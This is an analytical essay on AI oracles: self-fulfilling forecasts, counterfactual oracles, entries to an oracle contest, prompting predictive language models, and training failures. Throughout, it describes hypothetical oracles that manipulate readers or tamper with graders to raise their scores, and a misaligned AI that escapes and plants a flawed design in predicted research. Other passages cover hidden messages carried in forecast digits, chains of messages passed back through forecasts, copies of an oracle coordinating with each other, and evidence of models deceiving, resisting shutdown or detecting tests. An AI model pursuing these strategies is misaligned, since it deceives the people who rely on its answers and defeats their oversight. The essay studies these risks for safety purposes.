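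For an oracle that gives self-consistent answers, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using it only for questions that have a single self-consistent answer, and only if that answer is desirable. This avoids a choice between several self-consistent answers. However, the asker would have to know a lot about how people react to forecasts before asking for one.

### A range that leaves the oracle nothing to choose

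Heitzig accepts that an answer will influence its readers, since people consult an oracle to act on its answers. He wants to remove only the oracle's choice among several possible influences. In his startup example, the founder's investors will read the answer too, and announcing 10%, 80% or 90% would make that number come true. The 80% is unstable, because people's reactions would push a slightly lower expectation down towards 10% and a slightly higher one up to 90%.

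He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, which a rule determines in advance. The rule has to do more than require that the true probability, after the announcement, lie somewhere in the set. "10%" alone and "90%" alone both meet that requirement, so the oracle would still have to choose between them. "Anything from 0% to 100%" always meets it but is useless.

Heitzig's rule is stricter. Readers who hear a set may settle on any part of it and act on that part, or they may act as if they had heard nothing. The set must contain every probability that could result, and no others. In symbols,

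C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C },

where f(C′) is the probability of the event if people act on C′. The empty set is one possible C′, and it stands for the case in which people get no answer. Every set that satisfies the equation therefore contains the baseline, the probability of the event without an answer. Heitzig uses a theorem by Knaster and Tarski about ordered collections to prove that there is always a smallest such set, and the oracle reports that one.

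For the event with g(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p and a baseline of 0.3, the set must contain 0.3. Acting on 0.3 leads to 0.35, so the set must also contain 0.35. Repeating this step gives a rising sequence that approaches 0.4. If the oracle may report only unbroken ranges, the smallest one that contains all these values and their limit runs from 0.3 to 0.4. Acting on any single number in that range leads to a probability between 0.35 and 0.4, which is also in the range.

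Readers may also act on a range instead of a single number. For this case, Heitzig also needs the no-overshoot condition, which requires that announcing a range never lead to a probability outside the span of probabilities that its individual values would lead to. Under this condition, "between 30% and 40%" is the complete answer. More generally, if g is continuous and never decreases, the range runs from the baseline to the self-consistent forecast that people would reach by starting at the baseline and repeatedly correcting the forecast. If nobody reacts to forecasts, the range is a single number.

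The no-overshoot condition fails if vagueness itself alarms people. Savers who would stay calm at 30% and at 40% might still withdraw their money on hearing that the oracle can't be more precise. Heitzig's detailed version of the startup example also violates the condition, because he assumes that a wide range pulls the chance of success towards the baseline of 40%. The smallest set in that example covers 10% to about 26%, plus some scattered values up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90%, because people who start from 40% never reach them.

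A variant of the rule includes every self-consistent value and gives the founder a range from 10% to 90%. So she gets either an answer that omits the two futures in which she would probably succeed, or one that gives her very little information. The designers must choose between these rules, but they at least do so before anyone asks about her company.

A range can also depend heavily on the baseline. In the bank-run example, if the no-overshoot condition holds, a baseline of 55% gives a range from 10% to 55%, and a baseline of 65% gives one from 65% to 90%. This is because expectations below 60% fade, while those above it turn into a panic. An oracle that misjudged the baseline by a few points could reassure savers when it should have warned them.

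The rule works worst for forecasts that defeat themselves. The epidemic is certain if people hear no forecast, but the officials prevent it if people hear that it is certain. The set must therefore contain both 0% and 100%, and because it must be an unbroken range, it also contains every value in between. The pair of conditional forecasts is far more informative for the officials because it shows the result of each of their actions.

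Rewarding an oracle for an honest set is harder than rewarding it for an honest probability. Heitzig avoids this problem by dividing the work as Bengio and colleagues do. A predictor estimates what the probability would be after each possible announcement, and the search for the right set happens outside the predictor. The predictor's score depends only on the accuracy of its estimate for the set actually announced. He suggests that his rule could replace the audited criteria in their design, although their code releases one answer and his rule produces many.

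### Reactions that nobody observes

Both ways of finding a self-consistent answer depend on estimates of how people would react to announcements that nobody makes. If the oracle announces "30% to 40%", we can observe what happens after that announcement, but not what would have happened after "30%". Likewise, if the oracle always publishes a 10% chance of a run on the bank, and runs follow 10% of the time, the forecast is correct, but nobody learns whether publishing 90% would have caused a panic. The code that chose 10% might therefore have been wrong about which other forecasts were self-consistent, and might have missed a better one.

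Heitzig lists how to estimate these reactions among his open questions. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small situations in which a forecast can affect its own outcome, and adding the results to the training data. A predictor might learn from them how forecasts influence people in general, but they would be weak evidence about how a particular bank's savers would react. Publishing different forecasts at random would test this directly, but it would mean announcing numbers that are false by the oracle's own estimate, and a single unlucky announcement could ruin the bank.

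## Asking for work that people would have produced

If a counterfactual oracle's answer is a piece of work, such as a proof, instead of a forecast, it stays useful after people read it. Wei Dai's entries for the counterfactual oracle in *Contest* rely on this, and *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* reports that they won the $350 prize for the best question for this type of oracle.

In his first entry, the oracle predicts the best posts that will appear during some future period on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Usually people read the predicted posts at once. If an erasure occurs, nobody sees them and the forum's users carry on as normal. At the end of the period, a machine-learning model compares the predicted posts with those that got the most votes, and the oracle's reward is the similarity between them.

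This looks safe because people see only posts like those they would have written anyway. The oracle gains nothing by making a post more persuasive or brilliant than the real one, since that would make the two less alike. For the same reason, it can't go beyond what the forum's users would have achieved in the period. A longer period gives more advanced research but is harder for the oracle to predict.

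"Plagiarize the future" extends the idea to articles in any newspaper, journal or blog. Wei Dai suggested using it to prepare for disasters, advance research or make money. Predicted news is less reliable than predicted research, because readers can act on it. For instance, if a predicted story reports a dock strike, the port's managers may settle the dispute before the strike starts.

A third entry, "Superintelligent Agents", proposes asking the oracle what a committee of people would recommend doing next, then carrying out the recommendation automatically. The committee has to meet only after an erasure. It may recommend more questions to the oracle, such as "What would happen if the next action were X?" for several actions. If an erasure occurs on one of these questions, people do X and record or score the consequences. A final question asks what the committee would recommend if it knew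 all the predicted consequences. The system could make decisions in seconds that would take a real committee days.

The drawback of that speed is that a recommendation can take effect without anyone looking at it. The committee also can't safely ask about a dangerous action, since an erasure would oblige people to carry it out. With a 1% chance of erasure for each of 50 candidate actions, there is about a 40% chance that people will have to carry out at least one.

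The contestant cousin_it proposed a more open-ended question. The asker promises that, after an erasure, they will wait a week and then write the most useful message they can to their past self. The oracle predicts that message. The message could contain scientific papers, the location of a disaster or lottery numbers, so the asker doesn't need to know in advance what to ask about. A program can score the prediction by its similarity to the message the asker actually writes, as in Wei Dai's first entry.

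Another contestant wanted to ask the oracle how a citizens' assembly would vote on a law after months of meetings with experts, and to penalize the oracle for each vote it got wrong. Ireland held such an assembly on abortion, with 99 randomly selected citizens. The answer is only a vote count, which leaves the oracle little room for manipulation.

In "Debate prep", the oracle repeatedly predicts a coming election debate, and the candidate uses each prediction to prepare before the oracle makes the next. This continues until the candidate consistently wins the predicted debates or an erasure occurs. Each prediction describes a world in which the candidate has read all the earlier ones, so repetition can narrow the gap between the predicted world and the real one.

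### What a similarity score rewards

When people might write any of several texts, rewarding an oracle for similarity to the real one can lead it to submit a text nobody would have written. Suppose researchers are equally likely to write post A, B or C, and a predicted post scores 1 if it matches the real one and 0.2 if it is one of the other two. Predicting A then earns 0.47 on average. A mixture of all three that scores 0.5 against each earns 0.5, so the oracle will submit the mixture, even if its arguments contradict each other.

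The asker could instead have the oracle assign a probability to every possible text and reward it for the probability it gave to the real one. A program would then draw one text at random according to those probabilities. The result would be a post that somebody might really have written, though not necessarily the most likely one. Language models work in much the same way.

The wrong score can also leave the oracle with no incentive to predict accurately. One entrant wanted to commission a book that would raise public support for research on extending human life, and have the oracle predict the book. The entrant suggested basing the oracle's reward on how far the published book shifted public opinion or how well it sold. But after an erasure, the published book is the one that people wrote, and nobody has seen the oracle's version, so every answer would earn the same reward.

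### When a misaligned AI writes the predicted text

These questions look safe because people are supposed to write the predicted texts. One contestant asked what would happen if another AI system had written some of the forum posts to manipulate readers. The reply was to predict posts on a more secure forum, such as one that only a single research team can use. cousin_it argued that the problem was much more general, and Armstrong awarded him $150 for the argument.

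Suppose someone asks for the forum's best posts of the coming year. In the world where nobody reads the answer, a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with people's interests, escapes in November. It learns that an erasure hid the oracle's answer in January and that people would have read a prediction of the forum's posts if the coin had landed the other way. So it publishes a post that looks like excellent safety research but contains a design for an AI system with a flaw no reader would notice. An accurate oracle predicts that post in January, and its readers build the system.

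This can happen even though the oracle has no incentive to manipulate its readers and only reports what the forum would contain. The design removes the oracle's reasons for choosing a harmful text, but the people whose writing it predicts may still have such reasons.

If there is a 1% chance that such an AI would write the text, and the program draws a text at random, the asker has a 1% chance of reading that AI's work. This risk adds to the ordinary danger that the AI will appear later in the year. An oracle that gives only the most likely text would probably not return the AI's text when its chance is 1%, but it would once that text became the most likely.

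One contest entry is designed to limit the influence of any predicted messages that come from a misaligned AI. It borrows from differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics about people without revealing much about any individual. The oracle predicts 100 possible messages, which nobody reads, and a program reports one number about them, such as how many sound panicked, after adding random noise. If the AI wrote ten of the messages, the noise has to average about 14 messages in either direction to keep those ten from more than doubling the probability of any report, which amounts to one bit of influence. The report can still distinguish widespread panic from calm. But that much noise would make a research paper unreadable, so the method rules out all of Wei Dai's entries.

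### Messages passed back along a chain

cousin_it's worst case involves several forecasts. Suppose an asker puts a question to an oracle every Monday about a message that people will write two weeks later. Without oracles, a misaligned AI would first appear in the middle of week 10. Its message could persuade readers to build it within a few days.

1. On the Monday of week 9, the oracle predicts the message of week 11. The AI would exist by then, so it is the author. People read its message and build it in week 9.
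2. On the Monday of week 8, the oracle predicts the message of week 10. In the predicted world nobody reads this answer, but people do read the following Monday's, so the AI exists by the end of week 9 and writes the message. People now build it in week 8.
3. The same reasoning applies to week 7, and so on back to the first week in which anybody used the oracle.

Each forecast reaches at most two weeks ahead, but together they carry a message from week 11 back to week 1. cousin_it called this a bucket brigade, after the line of people who pass buckets of water to a fire.

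A variant of the problem arises when the question doesn't ask for a text. An oracle that forecasts a share price is scored after an erasure, and by then a misaligned AI might control the price. If the forecast's last decimal places contained a message that helped create that AI sooner, the AI could reward the oracle by making the forecast come true. Here the oracle takes part because doing so raises its score. Rounding the forecast to whole dollars would leave far less room for the message.

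The remedy that emerged from the discussion is to stop using oracles for N days whenever an N-day forecast is erased. If week 8's answer were erased, nobody would consult the oracle in week 9. The message of week 10 would then come from a world in which the AI doesn't exist yet, and the chain would break. When there are no erasures, people can use the oracle as often as they like. If someone requested a 30-day forecast every day and each had a 1% chance of erasure, the suspensions would take up about 23% of all days. With a 0.1% chance, they would take up about 3%.

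Suspension doesn't help with the last link. On the Monday of week 9, the oracle still predicts a message from an AI that would have appeared in week 10 without any oracle's help, so the AI arrives about a week early, but no earlier. A participant in the thread conceded that this was a fair concern, but guessed that people might have enough power after an erasure to halt research on human-level AI completely. Shorter forecasts reduce the danger more reliably. If a misaligned AI has a 5% chance of appearing in a year, the chance in any one week is about 0.1%. But a forecast of next week's research is much less useful than a forecast of next year's.

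The suspension must also apply to everybody's oracles. If a rival laboratory keeps using its own after the asker's erasure, the rival's answers become part of the predicted world and can restore the link that the suspension was meant to remove. A promise to suspend also protects only those who ask before the suspension. People who ask in week 8 rely on people in week 9 to keep the promise, even though the people in week 9 may badly want an answer.

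### Whether the AI would bother, and whether the risk is worth taking

Wei Dai replied that the AI would have to give something up in its own world to gain influence over a world in which the erasure never happened. The post can't help the AI in its own world, because nobody there read the oracle's answer. Philosophers discuss the same choice in a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor asks for the $100. If you pay, you lose money in the only world you will ever experience.

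An AI that cares only about the consequences of its actions in its own world would refuse to pay, and wouldn't write the message either. An AI that pays would find the message well worth writing, because a post takes almost no effort and, with a 1% chance of erasure, the world where people read the prediction is 99 times as likely as its own. Nobody knows which way a future system would reason, so the reply makes the danger less certain but doesn't give the asker much to rely on.

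cousin_it had concluded that people shouldn't use counterfactual oracles that give long answers at all. Wei Dai thought this too categorical, since such an oracle might still be the best option in some circumstances. For example, suppose a research group believes there is a 20% chance that somebody will build a misaligned AI within ten years. If the oracle's answers would prevent half of these cases but add a risk of 4%, using it lowers the total to 14%. If they would prevent only a tenth, the total rises to 22%.

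But the added risk grows with the chance that the predicted world contains a misaligned AI, so the oracle is most dangerous when people need safety research most urgently. cousin_it added that relying on oracles for that research makes this worse. The answers come from the world after an erasure, where a project that depends on oracles has to manage without them and is more likely to fail.

### Building an answer out of further questions

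An oracle that predicts unaided human work can't go beyond what people would do in the time allowed. In an entry that won $50, Evan Hubinger tries to get round this limit by letting the people whose work the oracle predicts consult it too. He applies iterated amplification, a proposal for training an AI system to match what a person could work out with that same system's help.

Suppose the question is whether a town should build a flood barrier. After an erasure, a person has to answer it, but may first ask the oracle what the barrier would cost and how often the river floods. The oracle gives and scores those answers by the same procedure. If M(Q) is the oracle's answer to question Q, and H(Q | M) is the answer of a person who can consult the oracle on other questions, the oracle's loss is

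L = d(H(Q | M), M(Q)),

where d measures how different two texts are. The oracle incurs this loss only after an erasure.

If each question leads to ten others, down to five levels below the first, there are 111,111 questions in all. At an hour each, answering them would take one person about 55 working years. With the oracle's help, the person answering the first question only has to read ten answers and spend an hour thinking about them.

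However, the design lets people read some of the oracle's answers before the machine has scored the main one. Wei Dai worried that the oracle would shape its answers to the smaller questions to make the main answer easier to predict. For instance, it could exaggerate how often the river floods so that everyone would favour the barrier. Hubinger first suggested rewarding the oracle only if erasures hid all the smaller answers too. But Wei Dai pointed out that people would then have to work through the entire tree of questions by hand, and would run out of resources long before they finished.

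A reader in the contest thread found a more extreme failure. The oracle could answer every question with the same text, a convincing argument that whoever reads it should give that text as their own answer. A person who consults the oracle about the river reads the argument and copies it as their answer about the barrier. The oracle predicted exactly that text, so its loss is zero. An honest answer would almost always differ a little from what the person wrote, so it would score worse.

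The trick fails at the bottom of the tree, where people answer without consulting the oracle. If the oracle maximizes only its score on the current question, it will answer honestly there. People one level up then read only honest answers, so honesty is best on that level too, and so on to the top. But if the tree has no fixed depth, both honesty and the copied argument can sustain themselves, as calm and panic can in the bank-run example. An oracle that maximizes its total score might also accept lower scores at the bottom to get perfect scores above. Armstrong gave another $50 to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano for a critique of Hubinger's idea.

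### The same question put to a language model

During the contest, one commenter noticed that these entries were starting to look like a roundabout form of supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples to predict what people did. Language models learn to predict text this way. In July 2020, members of the Alignment Forum discussed giving Wei Dai's first question to "GPT-N", a hypothetical successor to OpenAI's language models at the time. The user would type the opening of an important research post and let the model continue it.

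At the time, the models were too weak for this to be dangerous. One participant posted a model's attempt at an article on how to inspect the reasoning of machine-learning systems. The text began to repeat itself while it was still choosing a definition of artificial intelligence. The participants were more worried about what a much better model might write. In an article about misaligned AI, for instance, it might begin to predict what such an AI would say.

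The opening words of a prompt can also select a careless author. Suppose anyone who designs a working fusion reactor could see that the design could also be used to make a bomb, and 99% of inventors therefore keep quiet. Those inventors wouldn't write a text that begins "To make a fusion reactor", so a model given that opening will continue as one of the 1% who didn't notice the danger or didn't care.

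*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the idea its fullest treatment. It treats a language model as a predictor of the text its makers would collect from the world. A prompt works as a condition, because the model predicts what would follow if that text really existed. But the user can only specify what people would observe, such as an article that claims to solve a problem, and not that the problem has been solved.

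Two prompts given to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 show the difference. When the prompt was the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution existed, which is what an article with that title would probably have said. When the prompt presented the title as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, the model wrote that the report contained a full solution. The second text shows only that the model predicted bigger claims from such a report, even though it sounds more useful.

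Wei Dai's question is about the future, which is another difficulty for a model trained only on past text. An earlier OpenAI model often classified newspaper articles dated after 2022 as fake, even when it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. If asked for a post from 2050, such a model may write what someone today would write if they were pretending to be in 2050. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training on texts in order of date, or labelling each text with its date and web address, so that a future date has a definite meaning for the model.

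### Conditions that make a human author likelier

The better the requested text, the less likely it is that a person wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues use chess as an example. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game was almost certainly the work of exceptional human players, but by 2022 it was almost certainly the work of a program. One of OpenAI's models ended an article on the future of AI with the remark that an AI writer had written it. (Its makers had trained it further to follow instructions, which may have made it more inclined to say this.)

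The most serious case is an author that can fake whatever the prompt describes. Suppose the model thinks there is one chance in a thousand that a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, already exists and would produce exactly the evidence the prompt mentions. The chance that the predicted text is its work then depends on how likely that evidence would be otherwise:

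| Chance of the evidence without a superintelligence | Chance that a superintelligence is the author |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

A full solution to a famous problem by next month belongs in the bottom row. Even a model that isn't superintelligent could mislead people with a rough guess at what a hostile superintelligence would write. The one-in-a-thousand figure is the probability the model assigns, which the user may not know.

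Hubinger and colleagues describe several conditions that would make a human author more likely. The simplest is to ask only about the near future, before anyone has had time to build a powerful AI. This works for modest requests, but a great discovery within a few months is so improbable that the condition can do more harm than good.

The user can also describe a world in which AI progress has slowed, for example because a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. The researchers even consider a nuclear war that enough safety researchers survive to continue their work for decades. The event can be undesirable, as long as the model assigns it a reasonable probability. But no future event can rule out a superintelligence that already exists and is faking the evidence.

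Training only on text from before a certain date lowers that starting probability, because few people would have suspected a hidden superintelligence in, say, 2015. But the developers must then do without all later data. If they instead keep that data and describe an alternative past, such as one with a nuclear war in 2020, the model may treat the description as fiction because the data contradicts it.

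Developers could also remove AI-written text from the training data so that the model might learn never to predict an AI author. The filter would have to be almost perfect, because even a few AI-written texts it missed would teach the model that some authors are AIs. Even a perfect filter wouldn't remove text that an AI persuaded a person to write.

The user can make each request more modest by asking for a hundred separate pieces that each take a few weeks, instead of ten years of research. They can't feed one result into the next prompt, because a large body of research finished overnight is itself suspicious. If each piece independently has a 1% chance of coming from a hostile author, the user should expect about one such piece among the hundred.

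The easiest advice to follow is to ask for less. The user can write a series of prompts that describe increasingly impressive work, and stop when the output stops improving. Asking for anything more ambitious makes the model more likely to predict an AI author without improving the work. The approach can't be used to get work beyond what any conceivable group of people could produce, since asking for that practically guarantees that the model will predict an AI author.

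### After AI systems became common authors

Since 2023, AI systems have overtaken people in parts of mathematics and programming, as they had earlier in chess. Examples include OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts of October 2026 and the recent translation of a very large program into another language. A model trained on text that includes such work can reasonably predict an AI author when a prompt asks for the proof of a famous conjecture or a very large piece of code.

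This weakens most of the conditions. "Within the next few months" no longer suggests a human author, because capable AI authors already exist. A date such as 2015 still suggests one, but a result that was out of reach until 2026 would have been extremely unlikely in 2015, which pushes the prompt towards the bottom row of the table. Filtering is also harder now, because people and AI systems write texts together, as they did with OpenAI's earlier ten mathematical results. A strict filter would remove such joint work, and a lenient one would teach the model that AI authors are normal.

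An AI author isn't necessarily hostile, however. Much AI-written text presumably comes from assistants carrying out ordinary requests, and predicting more of it is no more dangerous than using the assistants. In 2023, whether a person or an AI wrote a text was a reasonable guide to whether it was safe to read. Now the user needs to know which AI wrote it and what that AI was trying to achieve, and a prompt gives the user much less control over that. Hubinger and colleagues suggest describing a world in which all the leading developers use the safest known method of building AI. They consider this more useful as a backup than as the main precaution, because it requires a good idea of what the safest method is.

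Prompts may also no longer work as conditions. Developers now train most assistants to give answers that score well with people or on automated tests, and Hubinger and colleagues were already unsure whether a model trained on human ratings is still best understood as a predictor. If it isn't, describing a human author in the prompt may change the answer's style without changing how the model determines its content.

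An asker with a counterfactual oracle can still specify human authors directly. The asker can promise that if an erasure occurs, ten named researchers will work on the problem in private for a month without AI tools, and have the oracle predict their report. With a 1% chance of erasure, this takes a tenth of a person-month per question on average. But the answer can't be better than what ten people could do in a month. For many mathematical problems, the asker would now learn more by asking an ordinary model for a proof and having a computer check it.

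## Whether a trained system answers the question as it was meant

Every safe question described so far depends on an oracle that pursues exactly the score its designers set for that question alone. Developers can't write that aim into a modern AI system directly. They start with a model whose answers are more or less random and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, until it scores well on a large set of examples. How the model answers a new question depends on the method it used to do well on those examples, and quite different methods can earn the same scores.

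### Incentives and selection

The issue came up in *Contest*, when entrants were debating whether an oracle would slant its answers to small questions to make a larger one easier. Christiano thought this debate was "a doomed game" because it relied on guesses about what the oracle would gain. Someone who argues from incentives concludes that the model won't manipulate because manipulation doesn't earn a higher reward. Christiano wanted arguments from selection instead, which have to show that training could produce a model that doesn't manipulate and that it will find one.

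An argument from incentives depends on the assumption that the trained model seeks the highest reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that a counterfactual oracle, which can be rewarded only when an erasure hides its answer from everybody, does best by forecasting honestly. This doesn't prove that a model trained on those rewards will forecast honestly. A model that doesn't seek the highest reward can also help the asker, because it may stay honest where lying would be rewarded, simply because lying was never rewarded during its training.

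The event with the reaction function 0.2 + 0.5p shows how much it matters how developers compare models. Suppose last year's oracle always output 0.3, so the event happened 35% of the time. A developer has two candidates to replace it, one that always outputs 0.35 and one that always outputs 0.

| How the developer compares the candidates | Expected loss of "0.35" | Expected loss of "0" | Candidate the developer keeps |
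|---|---|---|---|
| Both forecast the events in last year's record | 0.2275 | 0.35 | "0.35" |
| Each goes into service and forecasts events that people can still influence | 0.235 | 0.20 | "0" |

The false forecast of 0 gets the best score only in the second comparison, where each candidate gets credit for changing the outcome. Christiano had in mind the first comparison as the usual procedure, in which developers gather data while some model is in use, then look for the parameters that would have predicted those data best. Because the data already exist, no candidate can improve its score by influencing them.

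Christiano accepted that developers who keep retraining on fresh records will end up with a self-consistent forecast, and asked why that would be bad. It might be bad if the forecast is about a bank run, since the process could settle on a 90% chance of a run. But his main concern was to do useful work without creating a powerful optimiser that works against people, and a procedure that drifts to a bad forecast is not that kind of optimiser.

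### A counterfactual oracle as supervised learning

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai (2019) translated the counterfactual oracle into ordinary machine learning. An erasure means that the current question becomes a training example. The label is the correct result, such as the share price three months later, and the developers adjust the model to bring its answers closer to such labels. They keep training the oracle while it is in use so that it can adapt when the world changes.

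This version excludes from training the answers that people read, whereas Armstrong and O'Rourke give them a reward of zero. The two arrangements are equivalent for an ideal maximiser, but the zeros could mislead a system that has to learn from its rewards. Zero is the best possible quadratic score, so 99 answers out of 100 would count as perfect however bad they were.

Christiano had described the same idea under another name in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. He emphasised that developers decide whether a question will be a training example only after the system has answered it. If the system can't predict the decision, its training examples don't differ noticeably from the questions it answers for real. A system that behaves well on the training examples should then behave well on the other questions too.

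This holds for typical behaviour but offers little protection against rare disasters. Suppose the oracle gives a catastrophic answer to one question in a million and the asker erases one answer in a hundred. There is then a 99% chance that people read the first catastrophic answer before training has had a chance to correct the fault.

A language model's first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word of existing texts, has some of the same protection. The next word is already written, so the prediction can't change it. In this respect, the model resembles a counterfactual oracle whose answers are all erased. But the training texts are not a random sample of the questions people will later ask, so a model could treat a live user's question differently from an old web page. This is plausible, since Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some models can detect when people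 are evaluating them and adjust their behaviour.

The protection weakens further when developers train the model on human ratings, since the label then depends on the answer. Choosing a question that would be safe for a counterfactual oracle doesn't restore it, because the model was trained to answer under different conditions.

### A grader that the oracle might influence

Wei Dai thought it was wrong or misleading for Armstrong and O'Rourke to call their two designs "safe and useful". Some of the problems he listed have little to do with incentives. While an oracle is still adapting to a change in the world, its answers may be very bad and possibly harmful. An oracle that predicts people's behaviour only approximately may end up predicting someone who thinks like a human but has different values. An oracle could also come to believe that it is probably in a simulation whose operators will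 later change its labels, and give the answer it expects them to reward.

Alex Turner, another contributor to the discussion, doubted that anyone could keep the labels out of the oracle's reach. The grader is a physical machine, and the oracle is part of the same world. This led Wei Dai to distinguish several models that training might produce:

- One minimises the number that the grading program prints, so it would tamper with the program if it could.
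- Another minimises the real distance between its forecast and the share price. It has no use for a false grade, but it would gain by moving the price.
- The model that the designers want also minimises the real distance, but it treats the price as something it can't affect, even when it can.

These models give the same answers as long as training offers no chance to tamper with the grader or move the price. Developers would have to look inside the models to tell them apart. Inner alignment means getting a trained model to pursue the goal its designers intended. Wei Dai concluded that inner alignment was harder here than he had thought, because the model the designers want is "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

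Christiano replied that gradient descent, the standard training method, wouldn't encourage tampering. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the parameters in whatever direction reduces the loss on the current examples. If nobody tampers with the grader during training, tampering never reduces the loss. This is a good reason to think that training won't teach the oracle to tamper, but it doesn't rule out a model that learned some broader goal and would tamper at the first opportunity.

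### Goals that fit the same record

Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, examine this possibility for an oracle trained on historical data. The data contain no case in which the oracle's own forecast affected the outcome, so they can't show the oracle what to do in such a case. It has to generalise, and several ways of doing so fit the record equally well. For the event with the reaction function 0.2 + 0.5p, they lead to very different answers:

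| What the oracle has learned to do | Its forecast once people will read it |
|---|---|
| Forecast what would happen if nobody read the answer | 30% |
| Give a forecast that is still correct after people read it | 40% |
| Get the best expected quadratic score on this question | 0% |
| Get the best total score on all its questions | Whatever leads to easier questions later |

Rubi and Johannes call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores the effects of its answer when choosing what to say. They consider this ideal but unlikely to arise by default. An oracle can forecast a world in which no one reads its answer without being consequence-blind. They compare such an oracle to someone asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may still choose an answer that impresses their friends in the real one.

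An oracle whose goal extends beyond the current question can fail in opposite ways. If its goal is to give as many correct answers as possible, it benefits from a rapid stream of easy questions, whereas if its goal is to make as few errors as possible, it benefits when people stop asking. Both goals produce the same behavior in training, because the developers decide how many questions there are.

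It also matters whether the oracle's goal is to make the best forecast it can at the time or to have that forecast come true. Suppose it forecasts in January that a company's shares will cost $100 in June, and in March somebody asks it whether the company should sell a factory. An oracle whose goal was only to make the best forecast in January has no reason to influence the price, but one whose goal is for that forecast to come true has a reason to give whatever advice will bring the price to $100. Both would have done equally well in training on historical data, because neither could influence an outcome after forecasting it.

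There is some reason to expect a trained oracle to answer the question as it was meant. An oracle that aims for the best expected score has to estimate the probability of each outcome and then work out which report would score highest. An honest oracle can stop after the estimate. In training, the extra calculation always leads back to the honest report, so training may favour the simpler procedure. I find no flaw in this argument, but it only covers training in which an oracle can never raise its score by influencing the outcome.

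Rubi and Johannes think it plausible that an oracle would also come to care only about the current question, but they know of no way to guarantee this or test for it.

### Rewarding true answers

The same ambiguity affects honesty. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider questions about facts that a system's developers can't observe. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it reports what the system considers most probable. Developers can't see a system's beliefs, so they can only reward answers they judge to be true and hope that honesty results.

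Suppose engineers train a model to judge whether pieces of code are correct, using 1,000 examples simple enough for them to label without a mistake. Training could produce a model that reports its own judgment of the code, or one that predicts what the engineers would say. Either would get all 1,000 examples right. If someone then submits code with a fault too subtle for any engineer to notice, the first model would report the fault, while the second would answer "correct", as the engineers would have. Friedl and colleagues call the second model an evaluation simulator.

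They prove that this can happen even if the feedback in training is perfect. The theorem assumes that the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside the training examples, and that the training method doesn't favor any one of the models that do equally well on those examples. Such a method may produce the evaluation simulator. A companion result covers evaluators whose mistakes during training are ones a model can learn to predict. If the engineers always overlook one type of bug, answering "correct" earns the reward whenever that bug appears, and every model that performs optimally will be an evaluation simulator.

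Training a system only on questions with reliable answers prevents it from learning the evaluator's mistakes. But this training doesn't determine how the system will answer questions that nobody can check, which are often the ones people most want an oracle for.

The theorem doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is. Real training methods tend to produce some models rather than others with equal scores, for instance simpler ones, but it isn't obvious whether honesty or simulation is simpler. Developers could also use evidence other than the answers, such as readings from tools that detect what a model believes from its internal activity. Friedl and colleagues leave this open and offer no solution. They also assume that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, which makes the problem easier than it may really be.

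### Training that pays for influence by accident

Developers can reward influence without intending to. In the discussion of Wei Dai's post, Ofer gave the example of an algorithm that checks after each episode whether the model achieved its goal. The algorithm leaves the model unchanged if it did and replaces all the parameters with random ones if it didn't.

Suppose an honest model succeeds in 90% of episodes, while a model that uses its answers to make later questions easier succeeds in 99%. The honest model has a 0.5% chance of lasting 50 episodes, and the manipulative one has a 61% chance. A model that survives a long run is therefore likely to be manipulative, even though the algorithm never takes later episodes into account.

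Ofer later agreed that this reasoning doesn't carry over to gradient descent, though he thought it might apply to evolutionary algorithms. Christiano said most commonly used algorithms are known to optimise reward within each episode, at least roughly. He knew of no mechanical test for this, but suggested asking whether the algorithm is more likely to produce a model if that model's actions lead to high rewards in later episodes. For Ofer's algorithm, the answer is clearly yes.

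Evan Hubinger pointed to population-based training, in which developers train many versions of a model side by side and favour those that perform best over time. This can reward a version for how it influenced its own later tasks. He also thought a model might come to care about later episodes without such a reward, because that could be the more natural way to generalise from training.

A company could make the same mistake without using an unusual algorithm. Suppose it gives two versions of a forecaster to different groups of customers and keeps the one with the lower average loss at the end of the year. If every question has the reaction function 0.2 + 0.5p, the company will prefer a version that always announces 0 to one that gives the self-consistent forecast, even though gradient descent never rewarded either version for influencing anyone.

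Experiments with small networks fit this account. Hudson's networks, for example, learned to steer a decision-maker when their training factored in the effect of each forecast. The evidence Bengio and colleagues cite for language models is less direct. It includes deception, resistance to shutdown and awareness of being tested, which are different from skewing a forecast to make it come true. A reader of Rubi and Johannes's post was working on tests of whether language models optimize for more than the current prediction, but said the main experiment was unfinished and used a disputed definition.

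The event with the reaction function 0.2 + 0.5p would make a more direct test. Researchers could train a model on past events, give it information about how people react to its forecasts, and then score its forecasts of new events. A forecast near 30% would suggest that the model ignores readers' reactions, one near 40% that it accounts for them so that the forecast is accurate after publication, and one near 0% that it uses its influence on readers to get a better score. Repeating the test after different kinds of training would show which kinds lead a model to use its influence this way. A model that can detect the test might still behave differently elsewhere.

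### Copies that coordinate without communicating

An oracle that maximizes only its score on the current question may still cooperate with other copies of itself. Suppose two identical oracles each answer one question, and either can change its answer in a way that lowers its own expected score by 0.01 and raises the other's by 0.05. An oracle that chooses based only on what its answer causes will not do this, since it would lose 0.01. But an oracle might reason that its copy runs the same program and will make the same choice. If both change their answers this way, each raises its expected score on its own question by 0.04.

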